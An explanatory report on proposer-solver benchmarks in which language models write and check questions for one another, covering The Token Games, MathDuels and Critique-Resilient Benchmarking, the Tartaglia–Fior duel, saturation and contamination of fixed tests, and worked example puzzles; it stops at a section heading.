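# Proposer-solver benchmarks for language models: having models write questions for each other and score the results

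## What is a proposer-solver benchmark?

A proposer-solver benchmark is a test in which language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write questions for each other. One model, the proposer, writes a question and commits to its own answer. Another model, the solver, tries to answer it. The models swap roles over many questions and are ranked on both proposing and solving. Nobody has to write the test beforehand, and in principle it gets harder as the models improve.

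Suppose model A poses the problem of finding a whole number between 1 and 1,000 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, 3 when divided by 11 and 5 when divided by 13. A commits to the answer 135 before model B replies with 58. Division shows that 135 meets all three conditions, while 58 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 13. A's question is therefore valid, meaning that it is well defined and A's committed answer is correct. A has "stumped" B and gets the point. If B had also answered 135, A would have got nothing, and if A's committed answer had been wrong, B would have got the point. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) scores a round this way, but other designs use other rules. A had the easier task in this example because it could choose 135 first and calculate the remainders, whereas B had to work backwards from the remainders to the number.

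### What goes wrong with fixed test sets

Researchers usually compare language models on a fixed test set, with questions and answers that people write once and every model is tested on. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A test like this is simple to run and lets anyone compare this year's models with last year's, but it becomes less useful over time.

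One way a test can stop being useful is saturation, when the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much chance alone would shift the gap. If R is that ratio, the paper's saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study show saturation.

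On GPQA Diamond, the top five scores among the models that Henniger and Poesia list, which were current in the first half of 2026, run from 92.0% to 94.1%. Those scores give an index of about 0.95, in the highest of the study's five bands. But this figure depends on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n, which keeps a few enormous tests from dominating the comparison. Counting all 198 questions lowers the index to about 0.5. When they removed this adjustment across the whole study, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their order by saturation hardly changed. The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain. It is less doubtful that GPQA Diamond has lost most of its use for comparing the top models, and *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists it under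 "Legacy Evaluations".

The obvious remedy is a harder test, and people have repeatedly written one. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how mathematics tests went, in about five years, from school arithmetic to research questions that take experts days. Each step required rarer expertise to write the questions and check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, drew on a $500,000 prize pool. Marro and colleagues expect this to end in a "post-comprehension regime", where people can no longer reliably write hard enough questions, confirm the answers, or tell a difficult question from an ambiguous one.

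A benchmark can also separate models with easy questions if it scores the answers strictly enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected deliberately easy questions. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, so by that measure the test was close to saturated when it appeared on 24 November 2026. A stricter score, which requires consistent success across a family of four related prompts, spread the top five from 80.5% to 92.4%.

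The other complaint is contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. A good score may then reflect memorization. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the company had its GPT-5 model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or word-for-word details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the fix when given only a task's ID.

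Recall of this kind proves that a model has seen the problems, but it does not show how much that raised its score, although OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. On 23 February 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit judged about 30% of the tasks broken, for instance because the automatic tests rejected correct work.

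Preventing contamination would not necessarily prevent saturation, because a model can reach the top score on a secret test by being good enough. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions private did little to slow saturation, while having experts curate them helped. But only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence about secrecy is weak.

### Tartaglia against Fior

Henniger and Poesia took their idea for an alternative from the mathematical duels of Renaissance Italy, as did Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *MathDuels*. Both groups cite the duel that began early in 1535, when Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of mathematics in Venice. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other and lodged them with a notary, and whoever solved more in the time allowed would win. Xu and colleagues give that time as fifty days; a contemporary's letter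 gives it as "forty or fifty". According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, from Fabio Toscano's book *The Secret Formula*, each man would also owe a lavish dinner at the tavern for every problem he failed to solve.

The contest rules required each of the thirty problems to be of a different kind. Tartaglia followed this rule, but Fior's thirty all reduced to one type of equation, in which a cube plus some multiple of the unknown equals a given number (x³ + px = q). MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a collection of translated documents, reprints several of them. One is to find a number that makes five when added to its own cube. In another, a tree 12 braccia high (a braccio is about an arm's length) breaks so that the part left standing is the cube root of the part cut away, which gives x³ + x = 12. Fior was counting on nobody else knowing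 how to solve such equations. Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* identifies him as a pupil of Scipione dal Ferro, who had solved them years earlier and never published the method.

Tartaglia found a general rule on 12 February 1535, eight days before a deadline, though accounts disagree on whether it was for the problems or the solutions. He then solved all thirty of Fior's problems in about two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

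Much of this story comes from Tartaglia himself, who had every reason to tell it in his own favor. Fior had in effect set one problem thirty times, so the result depended on whether Tartaglia would solve it in time. If he hadn't, the score would have been 0–0. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the duel exposed a gap between the two men that no static test could have revealed therefore seems too strong. A set of questions that a solver will get either all right or all wrong provides little more information than a single question, and this is also true when the solvers are models.

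Still, the duel had properties that a fixed test lacks, and modern designs copy them. Spectators could check an answer, for example by confirming that a number satisfied an equation, without following how anyone had found it. Difficulty had no fixed ceiling, because a contestant could pose problems as hard as he liked, provided they were well defined and he could solve them himself. He also had little to gain from posing well-known problems, since an opponent who had read the same books would simply answer them. In a duel between models, this last property works against contamination, because a proposer that copies a hard problem from its training data risks meeting a solver that has trained on it too.

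Contestants were supposed to be able to solve their own problems, but this was only a gentlemen's agreement. Toscano leaves open the possibility that Fior was bluffing. Tartaglia took the rule seriously. After a later contest, in 1548, he called it "a very shameful thing" that his opponent, Ferrari, had set a question in public without knowing a general way to solve it. A committed answer replaces the gentlemen's agreement with a written record, but the record only helps if somebody checks it, and in some modern protocols nobody does.

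### From human adversaries to models ranking each other

Before language models wrote questions for each other, people wrote questions aimed at the weaknesses of the models of the time. Xu and colleagues name two such forerunners, Adversarial NLI (2020) and Dynabench (2021). (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another.) Tests like these can keep up with models as long as people can still think of questions the models get wrong.

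Meanwhile, models began writing questions as training material. MetaMath (2024) used them to generate math problems for training, and in Absolute Zero (2025) a model trained itself on programming puzzles it wrote. Henniger and Poesia explain that tests mostly avoided model-written questions because researchers worried that a problem might be ambiguous, lack a necessary condition or come with the wrong answer. Training can tolerate some bad problems, but a wrong answer key in a test penalizes a model that answers correctly. The 2026 protocols nevertheless use model-written questions to rank models, and much of their design is meant to keep bad questions from affecting the rankings.

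Four of these benchmarks matter most for this report. In The Token Games, two models take turns setting each other puzzles written as short computer programs, and running the program shows whether an answer is right. In MathDuels, every model writes mathematics problems that all the others attempt, and a separate model removes the faulty ones. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a protocol by Marro and colleagues, accepts an answer as correct unless a rival model identifies a specific flaw in it and judges uphold the criticism. SepaRank, from July 2026, has proposers write yes-or-no questions that several solvers answer with probabilities, and it rewards the proposer according to how widely those probabilities spread.

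These designs differ because their makers made different choices on the same few issues. One is how to check that a question is valid and an answer is correct. A few lines of code can check the remainder puzzle above, but not a long proof. For a proof, the designer must trust another model, bring in people, or go without a check, as SepaRank does.

The designer also has to choose how a proposer earns credit. If it earns credit when its opponent fails to answer correctly, its best question is the hardest one it can still answer itself. SepaRank instead gives credit for questions that draw different replies from the solvers, so a question that all solvers answer equally badly earns nothing.

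Benchmarks also differ in how they match models against each other and how they turn the results into a ranking. The Token Games runs a separate duel for every pair of models and shows both models the results of earlier rounds, so a proposer can adjust to its opponent. MathDuels gives all solvers the same problems, which makes them easier to compare but means the proposer can't tailor problems to a particular opponent. To rank models, Xu and colleagues average each model's solver and proposer ratings with equal weight, while Marro and colleagues keep the two ratings separate. A model that answers questions well but writes poor ones can rank quite differently under the two methods.

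Researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 when the rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It doesn't measure how far apart the entries are. For example, the two versions of the saturation index described above, with and without the √n discount, correlate at 0.92, even though most of the benchmarks moved to a different band.

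## How does a duel work when a program can check the answer?

In The Token Games, every question is a small computer program that also checks the answers. Henniger and Poesia took this format, the programming puzzle, from *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021). A puzzle is a function in Python, a common programming language. It takes an input x and returns either True or False, and the task is to find an x that makes it return True. As a puzzle, the remainder problem that model A set model B would look like this:

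```python
def mystery(x):
    return 1 <= x <= 1000 and x % 7 == 2 and x % 11 == 3 and x % 13 == 5
```

The % sign gives the remainder after a division. The function returns True if x is 135 and False if x is 58. There is no need for an answer key and no room to argue about what the question meant, because the code is the whole question. Any input that makes the function return True is correct.

As in Tartaglia's duel, checking an answer takes no knowledge of how to find one. Henniger and Poesia illustrate this with the Collatz conjecture. It says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep going, you will eventually reach the cycle 4, 2, 1. Every number that anyone has tried does. A few lines of Python could confirm that a number returns to itself through a different cycle, disproving the conjecture, but they wouldn't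 help anyone find such a number. ProofAtlas, a website that collects computer-checked mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open.

A proposer has to supply an answer along with its puzzle, so a model couldn't win a round with the Collatz puzzle, even though it could write the puzzle in seconds.

### A round from start to finish

A duel in the current version of The Token Games has 14 rounds. The two models swap roles after each round, so each proposes seven times.

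The proposer starts with a private scratchpad, where it can reason at length about what to ask. It then writes a function called "mystery", explains it, and commits to an answer, which Henniger and Poesia call the sample solution. The opponent sees only the function. In their prompt, Henniger and Poesia tell the proposer to make the puzzle as hard as it can and warn it of a penalty if its own answer is wrong, but they don't explain how the points work.

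Next, a program runs the function on the committed answer in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty or harmful code can't do damage. If the function returns False, crashes or runs for too long, the puzzle is invalid. The solver gets a point without answering, and the round ends.

If the committed answer passes, the solver receives the function and a few lines of instructions to find a value of x that makes it return True, with no mention of an opponent or a contest. The program then runs the function on the solver's reply. If it returns True, the round is a draw and nobody scores. Otherwise, the proposer gets the point. An error or a timeout counts as a wrong answer here too.

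A solver therefore earns no points for solving a puzzle. Suppose models A and B each propose seven puzzles. A stumps B once and writes one invalid puzzle, while B never stumps A and writes two invalid puzzles. A gets one point for the stump and two for B's invalid puzzles, and B gets one for A's invalid puzzle. The other ten rounds are draws, so A wins the duel 3–1.

Henniger and Poesia first posted their paper in February 2026 and have since enlarged the experiment. In an earlier version, 10 models played 90 duels of ten rounds each. By October 2026 the experiment had 18 entrants, ranging from the old GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was entered twice, the second time at a low reasoning setting. The entrants played 918 duels, an average of six per pair, and wrote 12,852 puzzles.

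### Two puzzles worked by hand

In one of these duels, Claude Opus 4.8 asked GPT-5.4 for a whole number x between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ such that x and 8x + 1 are both perfect squares. For example, 36 has this property, because 36 is 6² and 8 × 36 + 1 is 289, or 17². Mathematicians call such numbers square triangular, because 36 coins can form either a square with sides of six or a triangle with rows of one to eight. Claude's lower limit rules out the small examples, and anyone who tried the squares one by one from 10¹⁸ upwards would have to check more than 583 million before finding one that works.

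A much shorter method starts by writing x as a² and 8x + 1 as b², which gives b² − 8a² = 1. This is a Pell equation, in which one square minus a fixed multiple of another equals 1. Mathematicians have long known how to generate all the solutions in order. Here, each square triangular number is 34 times the one before it, minus the one before that, plus 2. The first two are 1 and 36, so the third is 34 × 36 − 1 + 2 = 1,225. That is 35², and 8 × 1,225 + 1 is 9,801, or 99².

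GPT-5.4 answered 2,507,180,834,294,496,361, the thirteenth number in this sequence and the first above 10¹⁸. The number is the square of 1,583,407,981, and eight times the number plus one is the square of 4,478,554,083. The function returned True, so the round was a draw. The code doesn't mention Pell equations, so GPT-5.4 had to work out that one would help.

Claude's committed answer was a different number, the twentieth in the sequence, which has 30 digits. Claude submitted a line of Python that applies the rule 20 times, for the sandbox to run, instead of writing out the digits.

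Gemini 3.1 Pro should have done the same in a round against GPT-5.5, when it asked for two whole numbers u and v such that u² − 61v² = 1, with v greater than 10¹⁷. This is also a Pell equation, and Pierre de Fermat set it as a challenge in 1657. It is well known because its smallest positive solution is surprisingly large, with u = 1,766,319,049 and v = 226,153,980. Gemini's lower limit on v excludes that solution, so a solver that has memorized it still has to find a larger one.

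The step is not difficult to describe. If u and v solve the equation, then so do 2u² − 1 and 2uv. Starting from the smallest solution, this gives the next one:

- u = 6,239,765,965,720,528,801
- v = 798,920,165,762,330,040

Gemini committed to these numbers instead:

- u = 6,239,781,660,251,608,001
- v = 798,920,404,068,305,040

The first five digits of Gemini's u and the first six of its v are right, so it evidently knew the method but got the multiplication wrong. The last three digits are enough to prove that its answer fails. Its u ends in 001, so u² does too. Its v ends in 040, so v² and 61v² both end in 600. That means u² and 61v² can't differ by 1. GPT-5.5 got the point without having to attempt the puzzle.

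Gemini's puzzle had a solution and might well have been a good test. In this protocol, "invalid" means only that the proposer's own answer failed. DeepSeek V3.2 lost a round similarly when it asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. It committed to 123,456, whose fifth power leaves 995,348, although 394,033 would have worked.

A model is therefore penalized for arithmetic slips as well as for posing problems it doesn't understand. Henniger and Poesia regard a wrong committed answer as a sign of overconfidence, which seems fair, since a careful model could have chosen smaller numbers or submitted a formula. The sandbox evidently runs whatever expression a model submits, so a one-line search through the million or so candidates would probably have given DeepSeek the right answer, and would probably have worked for a solver too. The duels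 therefore partly test whether a model realizes that it can have the checker do its calculations.

The check is also very literal. DeepSeek V3.2 once wrote a puzzle with 233,341,700,023 as the intended answer, and GPT-5.5 replied with 1, which also made the function return True. This rightly counted as solved, because DeepSeek had left the easy answer in. A result from a round between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to defend. Claude found the exact answer Gemini intended but put it between backticks, which programmers use to set off code in ordinary text. The backticks made the answer fail, and Gemini got a point for stumping Claude even though Claude had solved the puzzle.

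### Do proposers learn from earlier rounds?

Each time a model proposes a puzzle, Henniger and Poesia show it a history of the duel so far. For each of the opponent's earlier puzzles, the history contains the code, the model's own attempt and the result, but not the opponent's reasoning or explanations. In the prompt, they ask the proposer not to repeat old puzzles and suggest learning from them how to make the next one difficult enough. Solvers see only the current puzzle, so only the proposer can adjust to the opponent.

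Henniger and Poesia expected proposers to pose harder puzzles after an opponent solved one, and easier ones after getting their own answers wrong. But proposers may not always have the information they need for the second adjustment. Henniger and Poesia write that the history covers all previous rounds, but in their pseudocode for running a duel, a round with an invalid puzzle ends before it is added to the history. If the actual software works the same way, the history never shows a proposer that its own answer failed.

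The puzzles get slightly harder in later rounds. Each of the 918 duels contributes one puzzle to each round. Opponents solved 594 of the puzzles from round 1 and 490 of those from round 14. Part of this drop of 104 occurred because later rounds had more invalid puzzles, which opponents don't get to solve. Among valid puzzles, the share that opponents solved fell from 83.5% to 73.8%. These percentages imply about 711 valid puzzles in round 1 and 664 in round 14. So about 47 of the drop of 104 came from additional invalid puzzles, and the other 57 came from additional valid puzzles that opponents failed to solve.

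By the same figures, invalid puzzles decided more rounds than hard ones did, at both the beginning and the end of the duels. In round 1, about 207 proposers gave their opponent a point with an invalid puzzle, while 117 earned a point by stumping the opponent. In round 14, the numbers were about 254 and 174.

To measure difficulty more uniformly, Henniger and Poesia also gave the puzzles to three solvers outside the duels. The solvers' success rates fell by 0.33 to 0.81 percentage points per round, depending on the solver, or roughly 4 to 11 points over a whole duel. The actual opponents' success rates fell by a similar amount. The spread between solvers was similar in the earlier run with 10 models, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell by 8.2 points over ten rounds and GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 2.1.

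It is less certain why the puzzles get harder. Proposers may use their opponent's earlier results to raise the difficulty, as Henniger and Poesia intended. But the prompt also forbids repeats, and a model that has used up its most obvious puzzles may produce stranger and harder ones however its opponent did. Most of the decline in the share of puzzles solved had happened by round 6, when each model had proposed only three times. A model that was steadily adapting to its opponent's weaknesses would presumably keep improving after that. Duels in which the proposer is shown the earlier puzzles but not their outcomes would help distinguish the two explanations.

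### Is it only a test of programming?

Henniger and Poesia answer the concern that this format rewards models for being good at Python by arguing that a puzzle can be extremely hard while requiring only a basic ability to read code. For instance, any equation between numbers can become a puzzle, with a function that computes both sides and compares them. They also point out that the format's ranking of models agrees with rankings from tests that involve no programming.

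The square triangular puzzle supports them, since its code is easy to follow and all the difficulty is in the mathematics. For a broader picture, they had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, label the 900 puzzles from the 10-model run by topic, with about five labels per puzzle. Modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) appeared on 53.2% of the puzzles, text string handling on 39.8% and number theory on 29.4%. Most labels were rare, with 81% appearing on five puzzles or fewer.

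Some puzzles do depend on knowing how Python behaves. Gemini 3 Flash asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a negative whole number whose "hash", a number that Python computes from a value to look it up quickly, is twice the original number. The answer is −1, but only because the standard version of Python reserves a hash of −1 as an error signal and so gives −1 a hash of −2. Grok 4.20 lost a round after committing to negative zero as its answer, assuming that dividing 1 by negative zero gives minus infinity. That is correct under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, but Python reports an error, so no input could have solved the puzzle.

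Other puzzles amount to programming exercises. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a Brainfuck program of at most 50 characters that prints the letter Z exactly 1,000 times. Brainfuck is a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands, and no single command can repeat something 1,000 times. Claude solved the puzzle by putting loops inside loops. Solving this takes reasoning, but a person who had never programmed would hardly know where to start.

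In a small user study for *Programming Puzzles*, people with more coding experience did better at the puzzles. This may not carry over to models. If all 18 entrants read Python fluently, the differences between them will come from whatever else the puzzles demand, which the topic labels suggest is mostly whole-number mathematics and text manipulation. Henniger and Poesia's reply is therefore a reasonably good answer to the charge that the duels test only programming, but the duels test something narrower than "reasoning" implies.

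The format also excludes any question whose answer a short program can't check. A function can count the words in an essay, but it can't judge whether the essay is good, whether a summary is fair, or which of two plans is wiser. *Programming Puzzles* lists common sense, world knowledge and interactive tasks among the things its puzzles don't cover. Puzzles do occasionally draw on facts. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote one around a number from the first Bitcoin transaction record, which Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized. But a proposer can't simply ask a factual question and explain in words why its answer is right.

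Even within mathematics, a puzzle has to ask for an example. A model could answer the Collatz puzzle with a number whose sequence loops back to it and so never reaches 1, if such a number exists. If none exists, the interesting result would be a proof of that, but a few lines of Python can't check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose.

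## Who decides what is correct when no program can?

When no program can check the answers, benchmark designers need another way to judge them. MathDuels (Xu and colleagues, April 2026) accepts only problems with a short final answer and consults a language model when the answers disagree. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking (Marro and colleagues, February 2026) also allows proofs and long explanations, and has rival models look for mistakes in them.

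### How MathDuels writes and checks problems

A MathDuels proposer writes each problem in three stages. It first writes itself instructions for producing a hard problem in a given area of mathematics. It then follows them to write a problem whose answer is a single expression, such as a number or a formula. Finally, it turns the problem into a harder variant. When Xu and colleagues added the stages one at a time, the solvers' error rate rose from 5.1% to 9.5% and then to 25.0%. The error rate was below 25.0% in the tournament itself, where solvers' average score ranged from 82.5% in discrete mathematics, the hardest of six areas, to 92.2% in probability and statistics.

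The tournament had 19 entrants, some of which were the same model at a high and a low reasoning setting. Each wrote 30 problems, five per area, and every other entrant tried to solve them, for a total of 570 problems. A program compared the solvers' answers with the proposer's committed answer, treating different forms of the same value, such as √8 and 2√2, as equal. If they all matched, the problem needed no further review. If any solver disagreed with the proposer, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting acted as verifier. It could exclude the problem as faulty or decide which of the submitted answers was correct, and it excluded only 11 of the 570.

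Kimi K2.5, for example, asked how many subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave 199 as its answer, but the correct answer is 98. This is easier to see if the numbers are arranged as on a clock, where two numbers that differ by 11 or 10 are one or two hours apart going past 12. The task is then to count the ways to pick hours that are all at least three apart. There is one way to pick none, 12 ways to pick one hour, 42 to pick two, 40 to pick three and 3 to pick four, for a total of 98. By Xu and colleagues' count, which seems to include the proposer, 16 of the 19 models got this right. The verifier replaced Kimi's answer with theirs and kept the problem.

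In The Token Games, where nobody corrects a wrong committed answer, 28.2% of the puzzles in Henniger and Poesia's duels were invalid. MathDuels corrects such answers where it can, which is one reason it excludes so few problems.

### How good is the verifier?

GPT-5.4 was also one of the 19 contestants. It had the highest rating as a solver and came second overall, so it ruled on many disputes in which it had submitted one of the answers. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well repeat the mistake when verifying answers. It would then mark its own wrong answer as correct and penalize every model that got the problem right.

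A judge may also favor models from its own family. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, three models from Anthropic and OpenAI judged the same answers against reference solutions, and none scored its own family as much as one percentage point higher than the other two judges did. With an earlier, more fragmentary set of references, however, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Anthropic's models 1.4 points higher than the others did. The verifier in MathDuels has no trusted reference, so it has more room for bias than these judges had.

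Xu and colleagues tested their verifier, GPT-5.4, by having Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tournament's overall winner, repeat its work on 414 problems. The two models made the same decision about whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. But GPT-5.4 excluded only 1.9% of the problems in the tournament, so a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with it about 98% of the time. At its usual rate, GPT-5.4 would have excluded about eight of the 414 problems. If Gemini also excluded eight, they can have had only three exclusions in common, because they disagreed on about ten problems. The test therefore gives little reason to trust either model's judgment about which problems are faulty. Xu and colleagues are probably still right that the choice of verifier would hardly affect the rankings, since it changes the status of so few problems.

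The verifiers' agreement on answers is better evidence. Among the problems that both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time and differed on two. Xu and colleagues worked through those two by hand and found that each verifier had made one mistake. When they ran each verifier two more times and took its most common answer, both mistakes disappeared.

A comparison like this can't reveal mistakes that both verifiers make, and the design has a similar blind spot of its own. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about a shuffled deck of 52 cards. Given that the first king comes before the first jack, what is the probability that it also comes before the second queen? All 19 models received credit for this one. The correct answer is 10/11, which takes a few steps to confirm:

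- Only the twelve kings, queens and jacks matter. The first king comes before both the first jack and the second queen if a king is first among the twelve, which has a probability of 1/3, or if a queen is first and a king second, which has a probability of 4/12 × 4/11 = 4/33. Together that makes 5/11.
- The first king comes before the first jack half the time, and 5/11 divided by 1/2 is 10/11.

MathDuels doesn't require anyone to do this calculation. It runs the verifier only when a solver disagrees with the proposer, so if every model had answered 9/11, the tournament would still have recorded 19 correct answers.

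Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this agreement is stronger between more accurate models, so it may become more of a problem as models improve. It can also be hard to tell whether the models share a misconception or the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose official answer is B but which every model answers with D.

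Unanimous mistakes are probably rare in MathDuels, though. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, and an open-ended math problem has more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question. A unanimous mistake also has little effect on the ranking of solvers, because they all get the same undeserved credit.

It is worse if one model finds the right answer while all the others share a mistake. The verifier does look at the problem in that case, but it is also a contestant and has probably made the same mistake. On the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, which suggests how much accuracy can be lost by siding with the majority. The verifier also can't supply an answer of its own, so if no model has submitted the right one, it can only exclude the problem or endorse a wrong answer.

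### Correct until someone finds a mistake

Marro and colleagues ask whether anyone can show that an answer is wrong, rather than trying to establish that it is right, which is often much harder. A reader may be unable to check all of a 50-page proof but can often check a single step that a critic has singled out.

They call the evidence for such a mistake a witness. It can be a counterexample, an error in the algebra, a failed test or a contradiction, and a judge must be able to verify it from only part of the answer. If a solver had answered Kimi's question with 199 and a page of explanation, a critic would only need to show that the explanation counts a set containing both 1 and 12, which differ by 11. The critic wouldn't have to work out that the correct number is 98.

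An answer is "critique-resilient", and therefore counts as correct, if no critic produces a witness against it that a judge upholds within a fixed budget of effort. Critics can make three kinds of claim:

- **Incorrect:** the answer contains a specific error.
- **Ill-posed:** the question itself is at fault, for instance because it has two reasonable readings that lead to different answers.
- **Obscure:** the answer leaves out or fails to explain so much that nobody can check it with reasonable effort.

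A solver loses if a claim that its answer is obscure succeeds, just as it loses if the answer contains an error. This rule stops a model from winning with an answer too unclear to refute, but it also means a model can lose with a correct answer that it explained badly.

The protocol has two stages. In the first, the proposer submits a question with its own full answer, and every other model looks for flaws in both. A single successful criticism removes the question. In the second, a solver either answers the question or gives up, in which case the proposer wins. If the solver answers, the proposer can accept the answer, which gives the solver the win, or criticize it. If the question turns out to be ill-posed at this point, it is dropped and neither side wins.

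When the proposer criticizes an answer, the two models can debate the point for up to five turns each, and either may concede early. A panel of other models then votes on whether the criticism holds. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person decides after reading the criticism, the evidence for it and the debate. The person rules only on the disputed point and doesn't have to solve the problem or certify the rest of the answer.

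One case from the experiment involved a three-part question about operators, which are functions that act on vectors. The solver got the first two parts right, but in the third it mislabeled a Hilbert–Schmidt norm as the "trace norm". Both norms measure the size of an operator using a list of numbers associated with it. The trace norm is the sum of their absolute values, while the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For an operator with the numbers 3 and 4, the trace norm is 7 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5. The critic pointed out this error and an overstatement in the same part, and the solver conceded both. GPT-3.5 still voted for the solver, on the grounds that it had acknowledged its errors. The other judges upheld the criticism, and the case went to a person because the vote wasn't unanimous.

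### The eight-model experiment

Marro and colleagues tried the protocol on mathematics with eight models. Four were among the strongest available at the end of 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale), and four were weaker (Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). Three of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which makes Phi-4. Marro has received funding, directly or indirectly, from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

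Each of the eight models had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. The models could check and revise their work before submitting it, and they had up to five attempts to produce a question that survived the first stage. Even so, they failed to produce a valid question in 81 cases. The four stronger models each produced 44 valid questions, while GPT-3.5 produced only 8 and Phi-4 only 15.

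With seven solvers for every question, the experiment would have had 2,464 pairings of a question and a solver if all the questions had been valid. This is what happened to them:

| Outcome | Pairings |
|---|---|
| The question passed the first stage | 1,897 |
| The solver gave an answer | 1,819 |
| The proposer accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The proposer criticized the answer | 618 |
| The panel unanimously upheld the criticism | 566 |
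| The panel unanimously rejected the criticism | 10 |
| The dispute went to a person | 44 |

The last three rows add up to 620, two more than the number of criticisms, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. Solvers won 1,226 of the 1,897 pairings and proposers won 671. Subtracting the wins decided without people suggests that people upheld about 27 of the criticisms they saw and rejected about 15.

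About 7% of the disputes needed a human ruling. People also made 17 rulings on whether questions or their proposers' answers were sound, and 125 more for earlier attempts and preliminary experiments. The rulings took roughly 90 hours in total, or about half an hour each, including second opinions on difficult cases. The reviewers had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. Deciding a narrow point is evidently easier than grading a whole answer, but it still requires expertise.

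### Can weak models replace the human judges?

Nobody can yet test how well people judge mathematics that is beyond them. As a substitute, Marro and colleagues tested how well weak models judge stronger ones. They replaced the human rulings with those of each of the eight models in turn and recalculated the rankings. Even GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with the humans, and no ranking of solvers changed by more than the equivalent of two adjacent models swapping places.

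The stability of the rankings is weak evidence, however, because people directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, or 2.3%. Their other 17 rulings could matter more, since each affected whether a question stayed in, but most results didn't depend on a human ruling. The rankings would probably have been similar even with a poor judge.

The panel votes are a larger body of evidence. Every panel had six members, so at least two came from the four weaker models, and the panels were unanimous in about 93% of disputes. Weak judges therefore usually voted the same way as strong ones. But nearly all unanimous verdicts upheld the criticism, so a judge that upheld every criticism would have agreed with the others almost as often as the weak judges did.

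The instructions also make the judges' job easier. A judge must count a criticism as confirmed if the solver concedes, fixes the problem or supplies a missing justification during the debate, so it can often reach the expected verdict by noticing that the solver has given in, without following the mathematics. GPT-3.5 failed to do even this in the dispute over the trace norm. Under the same rule, a solver that gives in too readily can lose with a correct answer.

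Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4, which is stronger than any of the eight models, as a proxy for ground truth. According to its judgments, GPT-3.5 answered 16% of questions correctly and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale answered 99%. Yet each model's verdicts as a critic matched GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time, with GPT-3.5 at 95%. They conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

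This test has a flaw that shows up only in the detailed figures, which suggest that both sides rarely or never returned the negative verdict on the same case. Alongside each agreement rate, the paper gives an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that leaves out such cases. If there are none, an agreement rate of *a* produces an F1 score of 2*a*/(1 + *a*). For GPT-3.5's rate of 95.3%, the formula gives 97.6%, which matches the published score. The other seven scores fit the formula to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

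Nearly all of the agreed verdicts must therefore have been the same, so a critic that always gave that verdict would have scored about as well as the real critics. The test doesn't show that weak models can tell sound answers from flawed ones. A better test would give weak judges equal numbers of good and bad criticisms of strong models' answers, from debates in which nobody conceded.

### What does surviving criticism guarantee?

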